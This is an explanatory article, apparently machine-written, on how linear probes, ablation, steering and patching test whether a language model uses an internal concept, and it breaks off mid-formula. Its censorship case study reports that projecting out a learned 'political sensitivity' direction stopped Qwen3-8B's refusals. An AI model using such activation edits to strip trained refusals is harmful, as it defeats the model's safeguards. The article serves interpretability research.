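# Can linear probes trace an internal concept to a model's output?

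## What is a linear probe, and what would it have to show to explain an output?

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity, without changing the network, to find out whether they can read a concept there. The concept might be a word's part of speech, the truth of a statement, or whether a question touches on something a government censors. Probes take little compute and often score very well, and they have become a standard tool of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. It is much less clear what a good score implies about the model's behaviour. If a probe detects "politically sensitive" inside a chatbot just before the chatbot refuses to answer, that concept might explain the refusal, but several other things would also have to be true, and each needs its own evidence.

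### From a prompt to the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). Each list stays the same length throughout. It had 512 numbers in the original 2017 transformer, the design behind most current language models, and has 4,096 in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba.

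Each layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the numbers for "it" can come to reflect the chicken mentioned six words before. A feedforward step (MLP in the formula below) then transforms the numbers at each token separately. Both steps add their result to the running list instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as

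h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the list after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is the list halfway through the layer, after attention. The running list is the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token is an activation.

After its final layer, the model multiplies the last token's activation by a large matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a number called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model produces a refusal the same way, one token at a time, and never has to emit a single signal meaning "refuse".

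Each logit is a weighted sum of the final activation, which is also all that a linear probe computes. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the parts of a transformer pass information to each other through linear maps, so the information has to take a form that a weighted sum can pick out. To test this, they trained a small transformer with a nonlinear output stage on division in modular arithmetic. The transformer reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some training runs a linear structure appeared anyway, and in those runs the probe worked. For language models, this linear account is only a decent approximation, and Barez and colleagues list several representations that do not fit it.

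### The score and where its weights come from

A linear probe gives an activation h the score

s = w · h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and b is a constant. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and a probe for political sensitivity had w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. A question about Tiananmen produces the activation (2, 0.5). Its score is 2 × 2 − 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 3, which is above zero, so the probe classes it as sensitive. A question about baking bread produces (0.5, 2) and scores 1 − 2 − 0.5 = −1.5. The calculation for Qwen3-8B is the same, except that the sum has 4,096 terms. We can also picture w as an arrow in the space of activations, called the probe direction. The score then measures how far along the arrow an activation lies.

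Several methods can find w. Logistic regression converts the score to a probability (a score of 3 becomes 0.95) and adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) contrasts this with methods that start from the geometry of the activations. The simplest of these is the difference of means, which is the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative ones. If the sensitive training prompts gave (3, 1) and (1, 1), and the harmless ones gave (0, 1) and (0, 3), the averages would be (2, 1) and (0, 2), and the difference would be (2, −1), the weights used above. The constant −0.5 puts the cut-off halfway between the averages. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) introduced this method as "mass-mean probing" and reported that it found better truth directions than other linear probes did.

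Ridge regression treats the labels as numbers, and looks for weights that predict them with small squared error while also staying small themselves. It has an exact solution, which Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, used to study political censorship in open models:

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X holds one activation per row, y holds the labels, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how strongly the fit penalizes large weights. Some such penalty is necessary because Frank had 48 prompts to set the probe's 4,096 weights for Qwen3-8B, and without a penalty, infinitely many sets of weights would fit the labels perfectly.

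A linear probe can predict a quantity instead of a class. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained some probes to identify a word's part of speech and others to estimate how common the word is.

### How to read a detector's numbers

At a given cut-off, a probe's true-positive rate is the share of sensitive prompts it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts it flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares it classifies correctly in each group. If a probe flags 90 of 100 sensitive prompts and 90 of 900 harmless ones, its true-positive rate is 0.9, its false-positive rate is 0.1, and its balanced accuracy is 0.9. Even so, half of the prompts it flags are harmless, because harmless prompts are nine times as common as sensitive ones.

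AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen sensitive prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If the sensitive prompts score 3 and 1 and the harmless ones 2 and −1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. A detector with a perfect AUROC can still be useless in practice. If a new kind of prompt raises every score by ten points, the order stays the same, but every harmless prompt may now score above the old cut-off, which leaves balanced accuracy at 0.5.

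### Where probing came from

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the method its name, although others had trained similar classifiers on word representations the year before. They attached a linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks. In ResNet-50, a well-known image network, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they probed. Later layers cannot contain more information about the picture than earlier ones, but they hold it in a form that is easier for a linear classifier to read. Even in a small digit-recognition network with random weights, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. Language researchers took up the method, and many assumed that the network was using whatever a linear probe could find. Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*,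 a survey of this work, explained that researchers train the model first and the probe afterwards, on a different task, so a good score establishes a correlation between activations and a property. It does not establish that the model uses the property in its own predictions, a question that early work, in Belinkov's account, had "largely taken for granted".

### Four claims about one refusal

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, in Chinese, what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, when the Chinese army crushed a protest movement. The chatbot replies that it cannot discuss the subject, and a probe on its activations gives a high score for political sensitivity. Anyone who uses this score to explain the reply is making four claims.

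The first claim is that the concept is decodable, meaning that a probe can read it from the activations. This is a modest claim, since the prompt contains the word "Tiananmen" and a list of banned words would have detected it just as well. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) therefore counts a representation as learned only if no equally simple function of the raw input would give the same result. The probe may also be tracking a related concept, such as China, protest, or violent death. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar and Prasad, 2026) treats this as a separate question, called ownership. In its study of arithmetic, nearly every concept was decodable, but the directions for different concepts overlapped substantially.

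Second, the model has to use the information, so changing it inside the model should change the output in the way its meaning predicts. Li and colleagues give a simple construction in which this fails. The activation has two parts, the concept is stored in the first, and the later layers read only the second. A probe will always find the concept, but the output will never depend on it. Real models can show a milder form of this gap. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models encode which broader category a concept belongs to. In Qwen3 14B, a linear map could often recover the category, but the directions it found had only weak control over the words the model predicted. In two of Meta's Llama models, both recovery and control were relatively high. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap for a probe that separates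 true statements from false ones. Radford and colleagues found a case in 2017 that does meet the requirement. A single neuron tracked the sentiment of product reviews, and when they fixed it at zero or at one, the network wrote negative or positive text accordingly.

The third claim is about routing, meaning that some later step turns the detected topic into a way of responding. Showing that a model uses the topic doesn't establish routing, because a model that answers the Tiananmen question correctly also needs the topic, if only to come up with the right year and city. Frank's example of a model without routing is Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI. Probes pick out political prompts in its activations, but it refused none of them in English and only 6.2% in Chinese, and Frank concludes that its training never installed the routing step. That may be right, but the evidence is thin.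 Data problems kept Yi out of the paper's main results, the paper reports no intervention on it, and refusal rates don't count slanted answers, which adopt the approved political narrative instead of declining. Models whose training did install some routing can respond very differently from one another. Given the same Chinese-language questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave slanted answers to 94%, while GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered 88% accurately.

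Last, the words have to reflect the response that the routing selected. This is usually a safe assumption for refusals, since two human raters agreed completely on which of 128 Chinese-language replies were refusals. Their agreement on which replies were evasive was only fair, at 0.40 on a scale where chance gives 0. Automated raters do worse at identifying evasion. In another set of 96 replies, Google's Gemini marked 43 as evasive, and a human agreed on 14. A model can also stop refusing and begin to answer, yet still not give an answer. After Frank intervened on the political direction in Qwen3-8B, the model no longer refused to talk about Tiananmen but talked about Pearl Harbor instead.

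### Frank's four levels of evidence

That case comes from the most useful part of the paper, its ranking of the evidence a probe study can offer. Frank wrote 24 prompts on six topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, paired each prompt with a harmless control, and probed nine open models.

The first level is separability, which means the probe can tell apart the prompts it was trained on. Its accuracy was 100% at every layer tested in all nine models. This means almost nothing, because the same probe also reached 100% on food versus technology and on randomly shuffled labels.

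The level-two test is whether the probe generalises to a category missing from its training data. Frank trained probes on five of the topics and tested them on the sixth, so a probe had to classify the Tiananmen prompts, for example, without having seen any. Across eight models, average accuracy at the best layer ranged from 93.8% to 100%. This is real evidence of a general concept, but the accuracies are somewhat inflated because each test used two to eight prompts and Frank chose the best layer after seeing the results. For GLM-4-9B, accuracy averaged 78.8% over the middle and later layers, compared with 94.8% at the best layer.

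At level three, the researcher intervenes. Frank suppressed the political direction in four models while they ran (ablation) and compared this with ablating unrelated directions such as sentiment and formality. In Qwen3-8B, ablating a direction built from Tiananmen prompts alone cut refusals from about 100% to zero. Ablating a direction built from eight topics cut them only from 23.6% to roughly 18.4% on a broader set of prompts. Frank writes that ablation removed censorship and gave accurate answers in the other three models, but in the hand-coded sample, accurate replies rose only from 15 to 17 of 32, and evasive ones fell from six to four.

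Level four looks at how the model fails once the direction is removed. Of 96 replies from Qwen3-8B, 39% named the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date and 1% were accurate. In the other three models, no reply named a wrong event. Frank infers that the direction in Qwen3-8B carries facts about the topic along with the cue to censor it, whereas in the others it carries mostly the cue. Some of the confusion could also come from the ablation strength, which ranged from 2 to 20 in the Qwen3-8B experiments. In Frank's formula, a strength of 1 removes the direction exactly, and anything higher pushes the activation the opposite way. But treating the model's safety-refusal direction in the same way produced no wrong events, so a hard push alone does not seem to be enough to cause them.

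The first two levels give evidence about whether a concept is decodable, and the third about whether the model uses it. The fourth helps identify what the concept actually was. None of them measures routing directly. Frank infers routing when an intervention changes the kind of reply but leaves detection intact, and grants that other internal arrangements could produce the same observations.

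## How can a probe score perfectly and show nothing?

Frank's probes classified all 48 prompts correctly in all nine models, and the Qwen3-8B probes did just as well when the labels were random. A linear probe can fit random labels because it draws a flat boundary through the space of activations, and when that space has many more dimensions than there are examples, some flat boundary will fit any labels.

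### Why a boundary always exists

There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to colour three points red or blue. If the points lie in a plane and are not all on one line, a straight line can separate the red points from the blue ones in every case. With four points there are 16 colourings, and a line can separate the colours in only 14 of them. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions have red at one pair of opposite corners and blue at the other.

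We can get the 14 by adding a fourth point to the first three. For each of the 8 colourings of the first three points, a line can still separate the colours with at least one choice of colour for the new point. Both choices work if a line that separates the first three can also pass through the new point, because shifting the line slightly can put that point on either side. This is possible for 6 of the 8 colourings, and 8 + 6 = 14.

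Repeating this step gives a general formula, which usually carries the name of the information theorist Thomas Cover. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof for boundaries that pass through the origin. A probe's constant b lets the boundary sit anywhere, which has the same effect as one more dimension. The number of labellings of n points in d dimensions that a flat boundary can separate is then

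2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n−1, and is zero when k is larger than n−1. For four points in a plane, this is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. The formula assumes that the points have no special alignment, such as three on one line.

For 48 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, the sum includes every nonzero term, up to C(47, 47). These terms add up to 2^47, and doubling that gives a count of 2^48, or about 281 trillion, which is every possible labelling of the prompts. Even 47 dimensions would have been enough.

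A perfect training score becomes informative with enough data. In 4,096 dimensions, some linear boundary fits every labelling of up to 4,097 prompts, exactly half of the labellings of 8,194, and practically none of the labellings of 9,000. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, put the capacity of a linear classifier at two random patterns per adjustable weight, whereas Frank had about one prompt for every 85 weights.

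By the same formula, every labelling of 49 prompts is also separable. So whatever labels the first 48 have, one boundary that classifies them perfectly puts the 49th on the sensitive side, and another puts it on the harmless side. Cover called such a point ambiguous. The calculation leaves out two things that help in practice: examples of the same category tend to bunch together, and training methods tend to place the boundary in the middle of the gap. A probe that reliably classifies new prompts does so because the activations have some structure of this kind, so accuracy on new prompts can be evidence of that structure, unlike accuracy on the training prompts.

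### Food, technology and shuffled labels

Frank ran two kinds of control on training accuracy. The first used "null probes", the same classifier trained on three pairs of topics unrelated to politics (food and technology, science and history, geography and music), with eight prompts per topic. All three null probes scored 100% at all 12 layers tested in Qwen3-8B, as the political probe did, and Microsoft's Phi-4 gave the same result at 16 layers. The political probe's perfect score is therefore not evidence of a dedicated censorship detector, because the same classifier separates unrelated topics equally well.

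These null probes are an imperfect comparison, since 16 prompts are easier to separate than 48. Food and technology are also different subjects, and a model may well represent the difference. Shuffling the labels avoids both problems. Frank kept the 48 political and control prompts, reassigned their labels at random 200 times, and retrained the probe. It reached 100% training accuracy at every tested layer from layer 3 onwards in Qwen3-8B, even though the random labels matched no concept. The earliest layers were probably exceptions because the probe reads only the last token. Near the input, that token's activation contains little information about the rest of the prompt, so different prompts may have almost the same activation.

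### Testing on a topic the probe has not seen

The more demanding test holds out a whole topic (Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Xi Jinping and the Party, Hong Kong, or COVID). In that test, probes trained on the true labels averaged 93.8% to 100% at the best layer, while probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50% on prompts outside their training data.

Those two figures come from different tests. Frank measured the 50% on a split that mixed the topics, where probes with the true labels scored 73% to 100%. It is odd that the true labels could do worse there than on held-out topics, since training on every topic should make the test easier. The choice of layer may explain this, because Frank reports the held-out-topic scores at their best layer and doesn't say which layers the 73% came from. In a follow-up paper, *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) gives the held-out-topic range as 91%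 to 100%, again with null probes at chance. The contrast between true and random labels holds despite the mismatch, since random labels contain nothing that could carry over to new prompts in either test.

The test sets were probably larger than the two to eight prompts the original paper states, since those sizes add up to 24, not 48. The paper also reports 94% on Tiananmen, which is impossible with eight prompts but matches 15 out of 16. The published scores all fit if the true sizes were double, from 4 to 16. In that case, three models made no mistakes, three made one each, and the two weakest, DeepSeek-R1-7B and GLM-4-9B, made three or four each.

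So differences between models come from a handful of prompts. Frank infers that extra training in reasoning sharpened the concept in GLM-Z1-9B, because it scored 100% while its sibling GLM-4-9B scored 94.8%, a difference of four prompts. Frank also reports zero-width confidence intervals for the three models that scored 100%, but the method resamples the observed results, which always gives 100% when every result is correct. Even if the prompts were independent, 48 correct answers out of 48 would be compatible with a true error rate of about 6%.

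Choosing the best layer after the fact can't explain the high scores, since the best of 12 rounds of guessing on 48 prompts would average only a little over 60%. Frank also averaged accuracy over a band of layers fixed in advance, from 40% to 75% of the way through each model. For six of the eight models this changed the result by less than six points, and Qwen3-8B went only from 97.9% to 96.7%. But Phi-4-mini fell from 99.0% to 83.3%, and GLM-4-9B fell by about as much. Their best layers were outside the band, at layer 30 of 32 in Phi-4-mini and layer 12 of 40 in GLM-4-9B. The probes still generalise across topics in these two models, but political sensitivity is much more readable at some depths than at others.

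### Hewitt and Liang's control tasks

The 50% score on shuffled labels is a weak baseline, because a probe can beat it by using any regularity the sensitive prompts share, even a trivial one. A better control would give the probe a shortcut that also works on new examples, then measure how well the probe scores with it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a control of this kind, which Frank cites as a forerunner of the null probes.

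Researchers studying probes for parts of speech in ELMo, a language model from 2018, had nearly 40,000 training sentences. They worried that the probe might just memorise words. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) illustrates, a probe can learn that "walk" goes with "verb" without learning anything about the word's role in a sentence.

To build a control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45, and used that tag wherever the word appeared. If "walk" drew the tag for adjectives, it was an adjective in every sentence, in training and in testing. A probe can then do well only by working out which word it is looking at and remembering that word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, and tested probes on the first of ELMo's two contextual layers:

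| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on real tags, but it was also far better at memorising random tags, so we can learn little about ELMo from that advantage. Reducing it to 10 hidden units barely lowered its accuracy and removed much of the memorising. Dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting by randomly switching off parts of a network during training, did not reliably help. The linear probe had the best selectivity of the three, which is one argument for linear probes, but its 71.2% accuracy on random tags still shows a lot of memorising.

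Two papers criticise selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but a control task gives it the same tag every time, so the ideal solution is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most common tag for unfamiliar words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags reflects only the probe. It tested a method that extracts the answer by prompting the model. This method scored 74.48% on random tags, even though it was the most selective one in the paper's other tests. The model's activations make words easy to identify, so part of the control score comes from the model. Selectivity is therefore better for detecting memorisation than for measuring how much information a model encodes.

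Researchers can build similar controls for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well using position alone. One control therefore gave all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, so position could not be used to tell them apart. The real probes beat this second control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were using more than position.

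### The missing words-only baseline

The obvious shortcut for Frank's political probe is vocabulary. The sensitive prompts all concern China and the controls do not, so words such as "Chinese", "Beijing" or "Party" could link the five training topics to the sixth. In Qwen3-8B, the probe already classified the held-out Tiananmen and COVID prompts perfectly by layer 3, which is about what one would expect from a cue that needs little processing. However, Frank reports in the follow-up that the same keyword gets different scores at layer 16 depending on how the prompt frames it. That is evidence against a detector that reacts to single keywords, but a classifier that counts every word in the prompt might also give different scores, because different framings use different words.

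Frank reports no baseline that would settle this. The simplest would be to train the same ridge classifier on word counts from five topics and test it on the sixth. A stronger version would use the average of the prompt's input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the model's first layer. The embeddings for "Tibet" and "Xinjiang" are probably similar already, so this classifier could generalise from one to the other even if the prompts had no words in common. If it scored 95% on held-out topics, the published result would be no evidence that the model's layers had computed anything about political sensitivity, whereas a score of 60% would mean that the layers had added something.

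Hewitt and Liang ran a comparison of this sort by passing ELMo's word embeddings, which carry no information about context, through an untrained network that mixed them at random. A linear probe on the output identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, against 96.6% for the second layer of the trained model, so almost all of that accuracy was available without any learned use of context. They also used probes to find which word each word depends on grammatically. Accuracy was 79.9% with the untrained network and 89.7% with ELMo's first layer, so training contributed about ten points on this task.

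Even if the probe clearly beat the words-only baseline, it might simply be detecting China rather than political sensitivity. Harmless prompts about Chinese cooking or high-speed trains would test this, because a probe for political sensitivity should give them low scores.

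## How is it tested whether a model uses what a probe reads?

Even a probe that beats every control shows only that the concept can be decoded. To test whether the model uses it, researchers either remove the signal from the activations while the model runs (ablation) and check whether the behaviour weakens, or insert the signal (steering) and check whether the behaviour appears. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation suggests necessity only on a particular distribution of inputs, and steering suggests sufficiency only in a particular context.

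A tiny model can show how these tests work and how they go wrong. Its activation has two numbers, and both store whether a question is sensitive. A sensitive question produces (1, 1) and a harmless one produces (−1, −1). The model refuses if the second number is positive and answers if it is negative. We call the first number the idle copy, because it has no effect on anything, and the second the working copy. A probe on either copy, or on their sum, is always right.

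### Removing a direction

The simplest way to remove what a probe reads is to project its direction out of the activation:

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. After the ablation, the weighted sum w · h′ is zero for every input, so the probe can no longer tell inputs apart. For the probe on the idle copy, w is (1, 0), and the ablation turns (1, 1) into (0, 1), but the model still refuses. Anyone who trusted this test would wrongly conclude that the model ignores political sensitivity, which is the only thing its refusals depend on. Ablating the sum, with w = (1, 1), gives (0, 0) and removes the refusal, but this doesn't show which component of the direction mattered.

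The example comes from *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), which also gives an easy way to catch the false negative by training a new probe on the ablated activations. If the new probe works as well as the old one, the ablation has removed one way of reading the concept but not the concept itself. Jiang tried this on small networks trained to track a property of a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. On that task, probe accuracy in one network was 98.7% before the ablation and 98.8% after refitting. On a bracket-counting task, a transformer lost close to a third of its accuracy after the ablation, but a refitted probe was still perfectly accurate.

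Jiang concludes that neither a large drop nor a drop near zero shows whether the model needed the concept. This seems too strong for large drops. If ablating one direction does far more damage than ablating comparable random directions, the model depends on something along that direction, even if it could have used other copies.

Iterative null-space projection (INLP) tries to remove every copy. It trains a probe, projects out its direction, trains another probe on what remains, and continues until no linear probe beats guessing. If u₁ to u_k are the removed directions, adjusted to be perpendicular and of length 1, the full operation is

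h′ = h − (h · u₁)u₁ − … − (h · u_k)u_k

In the tiny model, INLP might remove the idle copy and then the working copy, which leaves (0, 0) and no refusal. This result can support the claim that the model needs the linearly readable information at that layer. But INLP may have to delete much of the activation to remove that information, along with everything else stored in the deleted part.

### Pushing and swapping

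Activation steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

If we add 2 × (1, 1) to the harmless activation (−1, −1), we get (1, 1) and the model refuses. Adding 2 × (0, 1) has the same effect on the output, while adding any multiple of (1, 0) has no effect. So a probe on the sum passes the steering test even though only one of the two coordinates affects the output. Successful steering shows that the output responds to some part of the direction at that strength, but not that the model relies on that direction without steering. Barez and colleagues also warn that steering can change several features at once or act through an unintended pathway.

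Interchange, which many papers call activation patching, avoids having to choose a strength by taking the new value from a real input. The model runs on a base input and a source input, and for a direction w of length 1 the researcher computes

h′ = h_base + (w · h_source − w · h_base) w

When the base input is harmless and the source input is sensitive, replacing the base's idle copy with the source's gives (1, −1), and the model still answers. Replacing the working copy instead gives (−1, 1), and the model refuses. Interchange supports a more specific claim than steering does, because the output should change to the one expected from the source's value. But swapping along the sum of the two copies also produces a refusal, so interchange doesn't reveal that one of them is idle either.

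An interchange can even succeed in a part of the model where the concept has no effect on the output. Suppose we change the tiny model so that sensitive questions produce (1, 0) and harmless ones (−1, 0), while the output still depends only on the second number. The second number is always 0, so copying the whole activation from a sensitive question into a harmless one has no effect. Yet an interchange along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) gives (0, 1), and the model refuses. This happens because the direction combines both numbers, so the difference in the first number between the two questions changes the second, which controls the output. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found a direction like this in a language model. It seemed to encode the positions of names in a sentence, but it was in a feedforward layer that contributed almost nothing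 to the task. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to this problem.

### Learning a direction from its effects

Makelov and colleagues found their misleading direction with Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), a method from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. A probe's training uses only activations and labels, whereas DAS trains on the results of interventions. The researcher first writes down a simple causal model, such as "if the topic is sensitive, refuse". For each pair of inputs, this model predicts what the output should be if the topic came from the source and everything else from the base. DAS then searches for a rotation R of the activation that makes the network's output match:

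h′ = R⁻¹[(I − D)R h_base + D R h_source]

D is a matrix of zeros with a one on the diagonal for each rotated coordinate to be swapped. Gradient descent adjusts only the rotation R, leaving the network's weights fixed. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts.

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The causal model first checks each pair and then compares the results. DAS reached 100% at the first layer, while no assignment of the two checks to groups of individual neurons got above 73%. It also reached 100% for a version of BERT, a language model from 2018, that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The swapped part of the activation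 seemed to encode whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But closer analysis showed that this part could be split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, so the concept can be misidentified even when the score is perfect.

A flexible search can also find effects that the network does not normally produce. In small, untrained networks that performed at chance, DAS could raise the score only when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Tanyel and Ayvaz (*Whose Effect Is It?*, 2026) studied a related problem in trained language models, where intervening on a learned direction often changes the output more than replacing the entire activation does.

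The original tiny model shows how this is possible. Replacing the whole harmless activation with the sensitive one raises the working copy from −1 to 1. Swapping only along the direction (0.38, 0.92) raises it to 1.41, because this leaves out the rest of the change, which would have lowered the number. Training that rewards bigger effects will therefore select this direction over the working copy itself. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model, a direction for the sentiment of movie reviews moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole final activation did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to match the effect of the whole replacement, most of the excess disappeared. A bigger effect is therefore not better evidence that a direction carries the concept, and the effect of the whole replacement is worth reporting for comparison.

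### Amnesic probing on BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test what information a language model uses. They chose six properties of words that probes could read from BERT's final layer, where each activation has 768 numbers. For each property, they ran INLP and passed the ablated activations to BERT's word-prediction step. Without ablation, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly, because they were visible in the input. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

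| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after INLP | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
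| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified phrase boundaries with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always guessing the more common label, but removing the boundary information did not harm BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses this information in earlier layers. Across all six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (p = 0.871).

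The lack of correlation is weak evidence, because with only six properties a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The number of directions removed also differed enormously between properties, and removing more directions did more damage in every case. For grammatical relations, INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing as many random ones did almost as much damage.

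The kinds of mistakes BERT made are better evidence of what it uses. In a second experiment, BERT had to predict hidden words. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech cut its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, "and", "of" and "a" became "rotate", "say" and "final". We would expect such mistakes from a model that no longer has the information that a grammatical word belongs in the gap.

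Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the first experiment for the top three properties in the table. This time random removal did more damage than INLP for grammatical relations and for the 45 parts of speech, so by the original standard there was no evidence that BERT used either property. They then tried two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average activation and the average of the rest. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. By removing only 12 to 45 directions, both methods reduced probe accuracy to roughly that of always guessing the most common label.

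Word accuracy fell to 79% when mean projection removed grammatical relations, to 65% when it removed the set of 45 parts of speech, and to 87% when it removed the set of 12. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at about 94%. BERT therefore seems to use all three properties, but most of the original collapse in accuracy for grammatical relations came from deleting nearly the whole activation.

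### When removal changes nothing

Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, chose a task where they knew what information a correct answer requires. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single phrase. For example, "I ate an apple" implies "I ate fruit", but "I did not eat an apple" does not imply "I did not eat fruit". The answer depends on how the two phrases are related and on whether the context reverses the direction of the inference, as "not" does here.

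The team used INLP to remove these features from the last activation before the answer. One version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, had an accuracy of 79.8% before the removal. Removing either feature changed this by less than 0.1 points, and removing both raised it by 0.3. Even removing the correct answer lowered it by only 1.6 points. Most changes in the other four models were also small, but a few were larger than five points, and some of those were increases.

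RoBERTa's unchanged score suggests that the removal failed, not that the model didn't use the information, since the information was the correct answer itself. The final classifier received only the ablated activation and still got about 78% right, so the activation must still have contained the answer, even though a new linear probe scored only about 41%. Rozanova and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. Their features had only two or three classes, so INLP removed few directions from a very large activation. In a control experiment, keeping as few as three random directions was sometimes enough for full accuracy.

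Later layers can also make up for a removal. When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points, so those layers had largely recovered the information. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. Some of this apparent self-repair may be a side effect of how transformers rescale their activations, an explanation that *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) credits to earlier work by Rushing and Nanda. Either way, the change in the final output can understate how much the removed part contributed. If our tiny model switched to the idle copy whenever the working copy was zero, ablating either one alone would not change the output, even though the model depends entirely on the concept.

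More thorough removal can overturn a null result. In Jiang's experiments on odd-or-even counting and combining permutations, ablating a single direction reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. INLP, which repeatedly fits a probe and removes the direction it finds, reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of network and task, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by less than 4%. The one convincing null result came from a single training run, in which INLP brought the probe down to chance by removing just 23 directions and the network still solved the task. Even in that run, the information may have survived in a form that no linear probe can read.

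### Controls on the intervention

The standard control removes random directions, and it should remove as many as the method did. This control can be too weak, because activations may hardly vary along a random direction, and removing such a direction does very little. Jiang therefore also ablated random directions along which activations varied about as much as along the probe direction, and this lowered accuracy by at most 0.4%. Directions for unrelated concepts, such as the sentiment and formality directions in Frank's censorship study, are a harder test because the model may use them.

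An intervention should also change the target concept completely and leave other concepts alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both with separate probes trained on different data. If the intervention is meant to change a concept's value, completeness is

C = 1 − δ(P_after, P_goal)

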